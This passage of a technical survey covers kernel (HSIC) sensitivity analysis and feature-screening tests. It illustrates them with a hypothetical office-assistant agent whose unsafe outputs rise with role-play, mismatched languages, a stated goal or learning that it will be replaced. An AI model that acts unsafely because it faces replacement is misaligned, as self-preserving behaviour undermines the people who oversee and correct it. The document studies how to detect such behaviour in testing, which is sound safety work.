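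He and colleagues also repeated an experiment that tested whether a person's age depends on one region of a face photograph, given the rest of the photograph. With a network already trained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that no single region was essential. The same network trained from scratch predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. The photographs were the same, so the extra evidence of dependence came from the poorer predictions.

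Shah and Peters propose a simpler test, the *generalised covariance measure*, which regresses $X$ and $Y$ on $C$ and averages the product of the residuals. It is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, so each error can shrink fairly slowly. He et al. show that the test is almost a special case of KCI, with linear kernels and equal weight on all values of $C$. It therefore has no power when the dependence averages to zero over $C$, as in their simulation.

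Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, point out that kernel ridge regression, the usual choice for this test, is slow when properly tuned and gives unreliable false-alarm rates otherwise. Their version of the test can use other kinds of regression, and tree-based models often controlled false alarms better in simulations.

Recent work has also extended conditional tests to data that arrive over time. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) limits the extra false alarms over a fixed period if its estimates of the conditional mean embeddings are accurate enough. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that earlier theoretical limits greatly overstate the damage from estimating the distribution of $X$ given $C$, and derives tighter limits. Both methods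 still need good estimates, so a conditional test on logs is best used to choose which features to randomise next.

### The total HSIC index

The methods so far test features one at a time. An engineer may instead want to know how much of the output's dependence on all the inputs involves a given feature, even when the inputs are correlated.

Plain HSIC can't be used for this, because adding a feature can lower it. The kernel for several features is the product of their separate kernels. Suppose the tester adds an irrelevant coin toss to the stated-goal example, where HSIC was 0.0025. With the kernel "1 if equal, else 0", two random runs have the same coin toss result half the time, which halves HSIC to 0.00125. The goal alone would then account for 200% of the HSIC for both features together. Adding 19 coin tosses would divide HSIC by about 524,000.

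*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* repairs this with *augmented kernels*:

$$k^*(x, x') = k(x, x') - \mathbb{E}[k(x, S)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x', S)] + \mathbb{E}[k(S, S')] + 1$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws of the feature. Everything before the final 1 averages to zero, so the kernel averages 1, and adding an irrelevant coin toss leaves HSIC unchanged. For augmented Gaussian kernels, the paper proves that adding a feature never lowers HSIC, even when the features are correlated, and that an HSIC of zero still means independence.

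It then defines two indices for a feature $X_k$:

$$F_k = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X_k, Y)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y)}, \qquad T_k = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X_{-k}, Y)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y)}$$

where $X$ stands for all the features together and $X_{-k}$ for all except $X_k$. The first-order index $F_k$ is the share of the total HSIC that remains if the tester keeps only this feature. The total index $T_k$ is the share that disappears if the tester leaves it out. Both lie between 0 and 1, but the total indices of all the features need not add up to 1. When the inputs are independent, these are the same as the HSIC-ANOVA indices.

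All the indices come from one set of runs. For 20 features, the tester computes HSIC once with every feature and 20 more times, leaving out a different feature each time. The paper's algorithm holds only one column of each similarity table in memory at a time.

The paper tests the indices on three models. For the Ishigami function, with independent inputs, the estimates settled after about 700 runs and ranked the inputs in the same order as Sobol indices. The second model is a financial portfolio:

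$$Y = 20X_1 + 16X_2 + 12X_3 + 10X_4 + 4X_5$$

All the inputs except $X_4$ are correlated with at least one other. As the correlations grow, the total Sobol indices of these four inputs shrink, because the other inputs increasingly carry the same information, and $X_4$ appears to dominate. The total HSIC index ranks $X_1$ first at every correlation strength, and at the strongest correlations it ranks $X_5$ above $X_3$ and $X_4$. At those correlations, fixing $X_4$ at its mean barely changed the distribution of $Y$, but fixing $X_5$ instead, as the Sobol indices suggested doing, clearly changed it.

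$X_5$ ranks high largely because its correlation with $X_1$ reaches 0.8. The paper states that both indices include effects that come from correlation. $X_5$ has the smallest coefficient of the five inputs, so changing it alone moves $Y$ less than changing any other input by the same amount.

The same happens in the logged conversations. With augmented versions of the kernel "1 if equal, else 0", the total index is 0.87 for role-play and 0.19 for prompt length, although length adds no information once role-play is known. A variance-based index of how much length improves the prediction of the unsafe rate would be exactly zero. The total HSIC index therefore cannot replace a conditional independence test.

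The third model simulates a cholera epidemic over 300 weeks, and its output is the whole curve of infections. The index, computed from 1,500 runs, identified the rate at which people drink highly infectious water as important and the human birth and death rate as unimportant, whether or not the inputs were correlated. The results for the other inputs differed considerably between the two cases. The paper attributes this difference to the correlations, but the comparison also replaced normal distributions with uniform ones of a different width, which could explain part of it.

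These models have at most nine inputs. Preliminary tests with many inputs went less well because the median distance was no longer a good choice of bandwidth.

### HSIC Lasso

*HSIC Lasso*, which Makoto Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2013, selects features jointly, so that a feature has to add something to the others. It tries to reproduce the centred similarity table of the outputs, $\tilde L$, as a weighted sum of the features' centred tables, $\tilde K_k$:

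$$\min_{\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_d \geq 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \tilde L - \sum_k \alpha_k \tilde K_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \alpha_k$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pushes small weights to zero, and the method selects the features whose weights remain positive. Da Veiga shows what the squared distance rewards by expanding it. Divided by $n^2$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y) - \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X_k, Y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l}\alpha_k\alpha_l\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X_k, X_l)$$

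A feature improves the fit if it depends on the output, but it costs something if it depends on features that already have weight.

In the logged conversations, this is enough to drop prompt length. With no penalty, role-play gets a weight of 0.0324. The HSIC between length and role-play is 0.0225, so each unit of weight on length brings a loss of $0.0324 \times 0.0225 = 0.0007$. Length's HSIC with the unsafe event is also 0.0007, so the loss exactly cancels the benefit and length gets a weight of zero. A larger penalty doesn't change this.

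The result depends on an accurate record of role-play. If the logs miss half of the role-play conversations, length helps to identify the missed ones and can get a positive weight. When two features are nearly identical, the method may keep either one, regardless of which is the real cause. It also gives no p-values, so the tester doesn't know how often it would select an irrelevant feature. Da Veiga recommends feature selection as an alternative to screening when inputs are correlated, but that work's experiments use only independent inputs.

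### Designs for dependent inputs

Sometimes the tester can't sensibly draw the features independently. For example, an email thread with 40 replies can't be 50 words long. Lambert and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulator of pesticide runoff from a vineyard, in which five soil properties depend on one another. When they drew these properties independently, the simulated soils held water in ways that real soils do not.

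An ordinary Latin hypercube assumes independent inputs. One extension for dependent inputs rearranges the values by rank, but it gives biased estimates. Another needs a formula for the dependence, called a copula, which may be unknown. Lambert and colleagues propose a method that requires only a way to simulate the dependent inputs:

1. Simulate a large sample of the dependent group, such as the five soil properties.
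2. Use a clustering algorithm, k-means, to divide the sample into as many cells as there are runs.
3. Draw one point at random from each cell.
4. Pair these points at random with a Latin hypercube of the independent inputs.

The cells are not equally likely, so the HSIC estimate weights each run by the probability of its cell. The test treats the five properties as a single input and applies a Gaussian kernel to them jointly.

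Lambert and colleagues compared three designs of 400 runs with a reference of 10,000 random runs, in which the soil group clearly influenced the output. The test detected this influence with the new design (p = 0.031), but not with the copula design (p = 0.096) or plain random sampling (p = 0.18). The new design's results for the other 11 inputs also matched the reference. However, each p-value comes from a single sample, so the differences between designs may be partly due to chance.

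A group test does not show which feature in the group matters. A tester who can simulate one feature given the rest can find out with the conditional randomisation test. For example, the tester could redraw the number of replies among threads of the same length. This works only if threads of the same length vary in their number of replies. If one feature completely determines another, no test can separate their effects.

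## Input features that matter only in combination

Suppose the office assistant's instructions are in either English or Finnish, and the emails it reads are also in one of these two languages. A separate fair coin toss decides each language. The assistant misreads its instructions and does harm exactly when the two languages differ.

| | English emails | Finnish emails | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
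| English instructions | 25% of runs, all safe | 25% of runs, all unsafe | 50% |
| Finnish instructions | 25% of runs, all unsafe | 25% of runs, all safe | 50% |
| Unsafe overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two languages together determine whether the output is unsafe, but neither alone helps predict it. Finnish instructions and an unsafe output occur together in 25% of runs, which is the 0.5 × 0.5 expected under independence. The other combinations also match independence, so each feature's HSIC with the unsafe event is zero for any kernel. The marginal null is therefore true for both features, even though the no-influence null is false. A test at the 5% level flags the language of the instructions about 5% of the time, whether it uses 50 runs or 50,000.

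### Combinations that leave a trace

Most combinations are probably less symmetrical. Suppose the agent is unsafe in 20% of runs where it has a stated goal and learns that another system will replace it, and in 2% of all other runs. The goal then has some effect on average, but the runs where the agent doesn't learn of a replacement dilute it. The table gives the approximate number of runs that a test of the goal alone needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

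| Runs in which the agent faces replacement | Unsafe with a goal | Unsafe without a goal | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 2% | 90 |
| Half | 11% | 2% | 230 |
| A tenth | 3.8% | 2% | 2,700 |

A one-feature screen can therefore find this kind of combination if the tester makes the triggering condition common enough. Including replacement in half of the runs helps, even if replacement is rare in real use.

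Language models respond to combinations of words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked different sets of words in multiple-choice questions and calculated how much each combination added to the score of the correct answer. The strongest 3% to 5% of combinations were enough to reproduce the scores closely. These effects can depend on the surrounding text. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template lowered the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. The experiments tested words within a question, not features of a scenario, and did not measure unsafe behaviour.

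### Testing pairs of features

The simplest fix is to treat two features as one by multiplying their kernels. In the example with two languages, the pair has four possible values. With a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the pair's HSIC with the unsafe event is 0.125. If the two were independent, a sample of 50 runs would give an HSIC of 0.0075 on average, so even a small sample is enough to detect the relation.

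Testing every pair of features is difficult because even 20 features make 190 pairs, and they make 1,140 triples. A Bonferroni correction for 190 tests lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to about 0.026%, and a permutation test needs at least 3,799 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

Strict thresholds also reduce power. Suppose the agent is unsafe in 15% of runs when the languages differ and 5% when they match. A tester who checks only this pair, at the 5% level, needs about 390 runs for 80% power. A tester who checks all 190 pairs needs about 900 runs for the same power, and with 500 runs would find this pair only about a third of the time. Checking ten pairs chosen in advance takes about 630 runs. The tester should choose them by thinking about how the agent might fail, because screening features one at a time would not flag either language.

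A joint test also flags a pair when only one of its features matters. If human review has a strong effect by itself, all 19 pairs that contain it will tend to have small p-values. When two yes-or-no features each split the runs evenly, the tester can avoid this by adding a new feature that records whether their values differ. If Finnish instructions add four percentage points to the risk whatever the language of the emails, the unsafe rate is the same whether or not the two languages match. An HSIC test of the new feature therefore detects only effects of the combination.

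For other kinds of data, Gretton describes kernel tests for three-way interactions, which suit causes that have a weak influence individually but a strong one together. Such tests usually need a new set of shuffles for every combination. Peach and Barahona's *Permutation-free high-order interaction tests* avoids the shuffles with statistics that follow a standard normal distribution in large samples when there is no interaction. This reduces computing time, but the tester still has to correct for the number of combinations.

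### How HSIC-ANOVA divides the dependence

HSIC-ANOVA summarises each feature's combinations without testing them one by one. ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, the classical method that splits an output's variance between the inputs and their combinations. In *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, Da Veiga proves that HSIC splits in the same way if the features are independent and each feature's kernel has the form

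$$K(x, x') = 1 + k(x, x'), \qquad \text{with } \mathbb{E}[k(x, X')] = 0 \text{ for every } x.$$

In other words, every value must have an average similarity of 1 to a randomly drawn value. For a yes-or-no feature that splits the runs evenly, a suitable kernel gives 1.5 to equal values and 0.5 to different ones. Durrande (2011) and co-authors developed a way to build such kernels from ordinary ones. Their construction replaces a kernel $g$ with

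$$k(x, x') = g(x, x') - \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x, S)]\;\mathbb{E}[g(x', S)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(S, S')]}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws of the feature.

To see why the condition works, take two features and multiply their kernels:

$$(1 + k_1)(1 + k_2) = 1 + k_1 + k_2 + k_1 k_2$$

If the features are independent, this product also averages 1, and the three-part HSIC formula shrinks to the average of (product − 1) × $\ell$, where $\ell$ is the output kernel. Therefore

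$$\mathrm{HSIC}(\{X_1, X_2\}, Y) = \mathbb{E}[k_1\ell] + \mathbb{E}[k_2\ell] + \mathbb{E}[k_1 k_2\ell]$$

The averages with a single $k$ are the ordinary HSIC values of the two features, and the average with $k_1 k_2$ measures what the pair adds beyond them.

With 20 features, the same expansion has more than a million terms, one for every combination. Testers therefore summarise it with two numbers per feature, the first-order and total indices $F_k$ and $T_k$ introduced for correlated inputs. When the features are independent, the *first-order index* is the share of the total HSIC that comes from the feature alone, and the *total index* adds the shares of all the combinations that include it.

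| Example | First-order index of each feature | Share of the pair | Total index of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages that must match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated goal and replacement, each in half of the runs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If a feature's two indices differ, the feature acts partly through combinations with other features. The indices don't show how strongly the unsafe event depends on the features. In the example with the goal and replacement, the shares add up to 1 even though the two features explain only about 10% of the variance of the unsafe event.

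The split fails when features are correlated. If long prompts often ask for role-play, the product $k_1 k_2$ no longer averages zero, and part of the HSIC cannot be attributed to either feature alone or to their combination. The split also cannot be used with conditional HSIC, because keeping only unsafe runs can make independent features dependent. According to R Documentation's *sensiHSIC*, the R package *sensitivity* allows HSIC-ANOVA with target HSIC but not with conditional HSIC.

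For correlated features, Da Veiga proposes *HSIC-Shapley effects*. A feature's effect is the average increase in HSIC when it is added to the features before it, taken over every possible order of the features. The effects always add up to 1. In the example with two languages, each language gets one half. HSIC-Shapley effects are useful for dividing credit, but they combine a feature's influence alone and its influence with other features into a single number.

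### The total-order test

As with plain HSIC, chance alone can make an estimated total index positive. Sarazin and co-authors therefore developed a test based on the numerator of the total index, $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y) - \mathrm{HSIC}(X_{-k}, Y)$, where $X_{-k}$ stands for all the features except $X_k$. The source code in *R/testHSIC.R* shows how the permutation version works:

1. Compute the table of $k$ values for the feature under test.
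2. Multiply the other features' $K$ tables together, entry by entry.
3. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 2, again entry by entry, and compute HSIC between this table and the output table.
4. Shuffle the feature's column, which reorders the rows and columns of the table from step 1, and repeat step 3 with everything else unchanged.

The p-value is then computed as in any permutation test. Shuffling the outputs instead would not work here, because it would also break their link with the other features.

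Sarazin writes the null hypothesis as independence between the feature and the output, which is the marginal null. However, the shuffle simulates a feature that is independent of the output and the other features taken together. When the tester draws the features independently, this is equivalent to the no-influence null. The two nulls differ in the example with two languages, where the marginal null is true but the total-order test will almost always reject with 50 runs if the languages are the only features. The rejection is correct because changing either language changes the outcome in every run.

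### An experiment with an added interaction

HSIC-ANOVA finds hardly any interaction on most standard test functions, so Sarazin had to construct a function that had one. The function's design follows from the kernel. HSIC-ANOVA studies often use the order-1 *Sobolev kernel*, which meets the condition above for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In *More about HSIC-ANOVA indices*, Sarazin, Marrel and colleagues (2022) showed that this kernel represents an input $u$ by the waves $\cos(\pi u), \cos(2\pi u), \cos(3\pi u), \ldots$, with weights $1/\pi^2, 1/(2\pi)^2, 1/(3\pi)^2, \ldots$. The largest weight is about 0.10. A combination of two inputs is weighted by the product of two of these weights, which is at most about 0.01, so an interaction has to be strong to be detected.

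Sarazin added the product of the two most heavily weighted waves to the Ishigami function:

$$Y = \mathrm{Ishigami}(X_1, X_2, X_3) + \gamma \cos(\pi U_1)\cos(\pi U_2)$$

Here $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, the $X$ values are the same inputs rescaled to between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the added term. The table shows how often each test flagged each input in 200 repetitions with 50 runs each.

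| Strength $\gamma$ | Test | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain HSIC | 88% | 7% | 22% |
| 0 | Total-order | 87% | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | Plain HSIC | 59% | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | Total-order | 92% | 94% | 7% |
| 100 | Plain HSIC | 65% | 70% | 7% |
| 100 | Total-order | 100% | 100% | 6% |

With 200 repetitions, each percentage has a standard error of at most about 3.5 points, so the improvement at strengths 10 and 100 is far too large to be due to chance. Without the added term, the two tests performed similarly on the first and third inputs, but the total-order test flagged the second input more often. Neither test detected the third input once the added term dominated the output.

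The indices estimated from samples of 500 runs match this pattern. Without the added term, the first input had a first-order index of 0.77 and a total index of 0.79. With the term at strength 10, they were 0.25 and 0.56. Sarazin concludes that the total-order test gains power when the total index is much larger than the first-order index, and has about the same power when the indices are close.

The experiment favours the total-order test because the added term is the pattern that the kernel detects most easily. Plain HSIC still detected the two inputs most of the time, because the added term makes the spread of $Y$ change with each input. In the example with two languages, the spread doesn't change, because the spread of a yes-or-no output depends only on its unsafe rate, which stays at 50%.

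### Many features

The Ishigami function has only three inputs. The total-order test becomes noisier as features are added, because its statistic includes every combination that contains the tested feature, and each irrelevant combination adds some chance variation.

For yes-or-no features with the kernel values 1.5 and 0.5, each extra feature multiplies the standard deviation of the shuffled statistic by about $\sqrt{1.25}$. Going from two features to 20 multiplies it by $1.25^9$, or about 7.5, while the contribution of the pair that matters stays the same. In the example with unsafe rates of 15% and 5%, testing all 20 features this way takes about 3,300 runs for 80% power at the Bonferroni threshold, while joint tests of all 190 pairs take about 900. The total-order test covers triples and larger combinations, which the pairwise tests can miss, but it is a poor way to find one pair among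 20 features in 500 runs.

A kernel with values closer to 1 would reduce the noise but also give real combinations less weight. A better option is to apply the total-order test to a few features that could plausibly interact, such as the stated goal, the threat of replacement and human review, and leave the other 17 out of the kernel. The test remains valid because the tester drew all the features independently. It can't detect combinations that involve the omitted features, except through their average effect.

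Chabridon and colleagues say that work is still needed on how these indices behave with many inputs and on which interaction patterns the total index detects.

Computing time is a smaller problem. According to Sarazin, the permutation version takes $(d^2 + 7Bd)n^2$ operations for $d$ features, $B$ shuffles and $n$ runs. With 20 features, 1,000 shuffles and 500 runs, that is about 35 billion, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. The R code also includes a version that stops shuffling early and one that fits a Gamma curve.

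### Kernels for features that are not uniform

The kernel has to average exactly 1 under the feature's own distribution, so a kernel that works for evenly spread deadlines fails if most deadlines are short. Sarazin and colleagues note that ready-made kernels that meet this condition and are also characteristic are hard to find for most common distributions, the exception being the uniform distribution. For most others, they advise adjusting a Gaussian kernel, which requires an extra numerical integration.

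The R package supports only features that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. According to its manual, users should transform other features and make the transformation part of the model. For example, the tester can draw a uniform number $U$ for each run, state a goal if $U$ is above 0.5, and use $U$ as the feature in the analysis. This is valid but loses some statistical power, because the kernel treats 0.6 and 0.9 as different although both mean that the agent has a goal.

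For yes-or-no features and categories, constructing the kernel directly is easier because the averages are short sums over known probabilities. With eight equally common languages, subtracting 1/8 from a kernel that equals 1 when the languages match and 0 otherwise gives a suitable $k$. For persona texts, the tester can generate thousands of extra personas and estimate the averages from their embeddings, without running the agent. For the estimators, Da Veiga assumes that the averages are known exactly and leaves the effect of estimating them from the same sample to future work.

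Sarazin and colleagues found that the order-2 Sobolev kernel, although technically characteristic, is almost the same as a linear kernel, and they warn against using it.

### Interactions depend on the kernel

HSIC and variance-based methods define interactions differently. Sobol indices attribute the whole effect of the Ishigami function's third input to an interaction with the first, while HSIC-ANOVA attributes almost all of it to the third input alone, because that input changes the spread of the output. *Kernel-based measures of association between inputs and outputs using ANOVA* (2023) points out that HSIC indices work with transformations of both the inputs and the output, and gives this as a reason to look for alternatives.

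A combination of features can have different shares of the variance and the HSIC, even for yes-or-no variables. In the example with a stated goal and replacement, the combination accounts for a third of the variance that the features explain but only a fifth of the HSIC, because the kernel with values 1.5 and 0.5 gives a combination of two features half the weight of a single feature. A small gap between the first-order and total indices therefore does not show that a feature acts alone. With kernel values of 2 and 0, the HSIC shares would equal the variance shares, but the noise from irrelevant combinations would grow much faster.

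The kernel also affects rankings. HSIC-ANOVA indices share a denominator, which avoids one problem with the normalised index, and Sarazin considers them suitable for ranking as well as screening. However, the shared denominator doesn't correct for the number of categories. In the earlier example, the eight email languages predict the risk exactly as well as a stated goal, but with kernels that equal 1 for matching values and 0 otherwise, the language's first-order index is only a quarter of the goal's. Software packages can also define the indices differently. The package that R-universe's *Which parameters change the shape of the output distribution?* describes divides by a different quantity in its total-order index, so its values are not comparable with Da Veiga's.

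## Results on simulators, image classifiers and language-model agents

Engineers have tested HSIC screening most thoroughly on simulators, where they can check the results against a known formula or held-out runs. A 2022 method applies HSIC to image classifiers, one image at a time. No published study appears to have used HSIC to screen the features of prompts or scenarios for influence on a language model's unsafe outputs, although one large experiment has a suitable design.

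### Functions with known answers

De Lozzo and Marrel built functions whose influential inputs they knew in advance. Some of these functions add together a linear effect, an exponential effect and a sine wave. Each effect contributes the same variance, so the inputs have equal Sobol indices. The table shows each input's share of the total under three measures, in the order linear, exponential, sine. The HSIC and distance correlation figures are averages over 100 samples of 1,000 runs each.

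| Effects in the function | Sobol | HSIC | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, exponential | 50%, 50% | 62%, 38% | 57%, 43% |
| Line, wave | 50%, 50% | 55%, 45% | 63%, 37% |
| Exponential, wave | 50%, 50% | 44%, 56% | 56%, 44% |
| Line, exponential, wave | 33% each | 38%, 31%, 31% | 41%, 35%, 24% |

HSIC gives linear effects more weight than their share of the variance, and oscillating effects more weight than distance correlation does. An HSIC ranking therefore depends partly on the shape of each feature's effect, as well as its size.

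The measures disagree more strongly when one input acts only by scaling the effect of another:

$$Y = h(X_1)\,\big(1 + \alpha\, h(X_2)\big)$$

Here $h$ is an exponential curve with mean zero and variance one. All of the variance involves $X_1$, so its total Sobol index is 1, while that of $X_2$ is $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$, which is always lower. But with $\alpha = 2$, the HSIC of $X_2$ is 3.5 times that of $X_1$, because $X_2$ determines how widely the output spreads and HSIC detects changes in spread. The choice of measure would therefore change which input a tester studies first.

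De Lozzo and Marrel tested screening on a function with five influential inputs and 50 added irrelevant ones. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times at each sample size, using a resampling test at the 5% level.

| Runs | Power, HSIC | Power, distance correlation | False alarms, HSIC | HSIC sorts all 55 inputs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 23% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 25 | 39% | 58% | 5.0% | 0% |
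| 50 | 70% | 89% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 5.0% | 7% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 7% |

With 200 runs, the HSIC test found every influential input and had the intended false-alarm rate, but it classified all 55 inputs correctly only 7% of the time. At a 5% significance level, the probability of no false alarms among 50 irrelevant inputs is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and more runs cannot raise it. A Bonferroni threshold would raise it to about 95%.

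Distance correlation had more power than HSIC here, whereas HSIC did at least as well in Gretton and colleagues' experiments. The function probably explains the difference. Its average output changes linearly with each influential input, and distance correlation gives linear trends more weight than HSIC does with a fairly narrow kernel. De Lozzo and Marrel used such a kernel, with a bandwidth of about 0.7 standard deviations in the notation used above.

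They also report that Pearson correlation missed all five influential inputs in 500 runs, with an average p-value of 1. This is surprising because correlation should easily detect a straight-line trend. Irrelevant inputs have an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 1 suggests that they tested only for rising trends, while the function's trends fall. The result is poor evidence that HSIC is needed to find this function's influential inputs.

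A smaller experiment tested HSIC Lasso on five influential and five irrelevant inputs. With 200 runs and a penalty chosen by ordinary cross-validation, the method kept 62% of the irrelevant inputs. De Lozzo and Marrel's modified cross-validation reduced this to 8%, and a resampling test on the same regression weights kept 4.5%. Testers who use HSIC Lasso with default settings can therefore expect many false positives.

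### Simulated reactor accidents

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and a nuclear reactor loses cooling water. The simulators in the following studies calculate the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel reach. Nobody knows which inputs are truly influential, so engineers test a screen by checking whether the inputs it keeps are enough to predict the temperature.

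In *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, Iooss and Marrel (2019) varied 27 physical parameters in 500 runs. They kept the 11 whose HSIC tests were significant at the 10% level. They then added these inputs to a surrogate one at a time, in order of normalised HSIC, and used the finished surrogate to estimate Sobol indices.

| Input | Normalised HSIC | First-order Sobol index | Variance the surrogate explains so far |
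|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-water friction in the hot legs | 0.39 | 59% | 60% |
| Minimum film temperature in the core | 0.04 | 3% | 64% |
| Steam-water friction at the steam generator inlet | 0.02 | 8% | 70% |
| Wall friction at the break | 0.02 | 8% | 79% |
| Seven other inputs | 0.01 each | 0–2% each | 87% |

The surrogate explained 90% of the variance in 600 new runs, so the screen lost little that matters for average predictions. The ranking was less reliable, since HSIC placed the film temperature second even though two lower-ranked inputs have more than twice its Sobol index.

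Three of the 11 selected inputs have a Sobol index that rounds to zero. If 16 or more of the 27 inputs had no influence, a test at the 10% level would flag about two of them by chance, so some of the three may be false alarms. They may also affect the temperature without changing its average. When the sample grew from 300 to 500 runs, only two or three inputs with very low HSIC values moved in or out of the selection. The runs came from a space-filling Latin hypercube, so the p-values may not be exact.

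*The ICSCREAM methodology* describes a harder problem that involves full-size reactor models and focuses on the highest temperatures. One case had 96 inputs and 889 random runs, and the other had 97 inputs and 1,000 runs. The engineers defined the critical event as a temperature in the top tenth, above about 673°C in one case and 672°C in the other. They tested each input with both ordinary HSIC and target HSIC, which measures dependence on the critical event alone, and combined the results.

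At the 5% level, the combined tests kept just over 20 inputs in each case. In the 96-input case, the target tests mostly agreed with the ordinary ones. The two additional inputs they identified as very influential were the residual power and the law for how the pumps perform when steam mixes with the water. Testing only the temperature as a whole could have missed their importance for the hottest accidents.

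The surrogates explained about 80% of the variance in each case, and adding the rejected inputs did not improve them. If about 75 inputs were irrelevant, tests at the 5% level would flag about four of them by chance. In the 96-input case, the two top-ranked inputs were the time when the pumps stop and the size of the break. The engineers drew the stopping time from a range that depended on the break size, so part of the apparent influence of one could come from the other.

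In the 97-input case, the engineers wanted to find the most dangerous values of ten inputs. The tests kept only two of these ten, but the engineers sensibly included the other eight in the surrogate as a precaution.

Marrel and Iooss (2026) used 700 runs of the 27-input simulator to build three surrogates and 300 to test them. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual probability that a prediction interval contains the true temperature.

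| Surrogate | Inputs or combinations | Accuracy (share of variance explained) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 27 | 0.936 | 0.062 |
| Inputs that passed an HSIC screen at 10% | 10 | 0.929 | 0.087 |
| Weighted combinations of 20 screened inputs | 6 | 0.934 | 0.047 |

Removing 17 inputs barely changed the accuracy but raised the average error in the stated probabilities from 6.2 to 8.7 percentage points. This matters in a safety study, where analysts need to know how wrong a prediction might be. The best-calibrated surrogate came from a more lenient screen. Marrel and Iooss kept 20 inputs, fitted a first surrogate, and found the six weighted combinations of inputs along which the temperature changed most. The table compares the surrogates on a single split of the data, so small differences may be due to chance.

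These results support using HSIC with a few hundred simulator runs to shorten a list of numerical inputs, but they do not show that the same number of runs is enough for a language-model agent. The strongest input in the 2019 study had a normalised HSIC of 0.39, compared with 0.028 for the stated goal that raised the office assistant's unsafe rate from 5% to 15%. Values from different kernels are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. A simulator gives a precise temperature with no random noise, while an unsafe event is a yes-or-no output that depends partly on chance.

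### Image classifiers

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used HSIC to find which parts of an image a neural network relies on. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches.
2. Generate 764 or 1,536 random masks. Each mask blacks out every patch with probability one half.
3. Run the classifier on each masked image and record its output.
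4. Compute HSIC between the output and whether each patch was visible.
5. Display the 49 HSIC values as a heat map over the image.

Ranking by HSIC works better here than in most screens because every patch takes the same two values equally often and uses the same kernel, which puts the HSIC values on a common scale. But the method gives no p-values, so the map does not show which of the weaker patches have scores that differ from chance.

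According to Novello and colleagues, estimating HSIC takes $n$ runs, while estimating Sobol indices with a comparable error takes $n(d+2)$ runs for $d$ patches. With 49 patches, Sobol indices need 51 times as many runs. The measured savings were smaller because the methods did not use the same $n$.

They tested the method on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with four networks. The deletion score measures how quickly the network's confidence falls as patches disappear from the image, starting with the most important, so lower is better. The insertion score measures how quickly confidence rises as patches appear on a blank image in the same order, so higher is better. The table gives the results for the network ResNet50. RISE is an older method that also uses random masks.

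| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |

HSIC had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods, and RISE had the best insertion scores. Novello and colleagues suggest that insertion gives higher scores to the more spread-out maps that RISE produces. In a separate test on 100 images, the patch ranking stabilised after fewer runs with HSIC than with RISE or Sobol indices.

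They also explained the outputs of YOLOv4, a network that locates objects in photographs. HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for Kernel SHAP, another black-box method. It scored better on insertion and worse on deletion. However, HSIC used 764 masks and the other methods used 5,000, which accounts for most of the speed-up. The comparison does not show how well the other methods would have scored with 764 masks.

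With the kernel values of 1.5 and 0.5 used in HSIC-ANOVA, the method can also measure what two patches contribute together. In a photograph of a puma, the strongest pair was the left and right whiskers, which scored 9.2, while the most important single patch scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose this image as an illustration and note that not all images show significant interactions. A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs, and the largest of so many estimates can be high by chance.

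Xplique, an open-source library of explanation methods, now includes the HSIC method. Each heat map explains the network's output for only one image. A patch that contains a whisker in one photograph may contain a roof in the next, so the 49 features don't have a consistent meaning across images. To find out what makes a classifier fail in general, a tester would need to randomly vary features that apply to every image, such as the lighting or the weather. Similarly, masking sentences in one prompt could show which sentences affect that prompt's answer, but not which kinds of prompts are dangerous.

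### Language-model agents

Researchers have applied HSIC to language models and other neural networks for tasks other than screening input features, such as detecting hallucinations. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a model has "unlearned" part of its training data.

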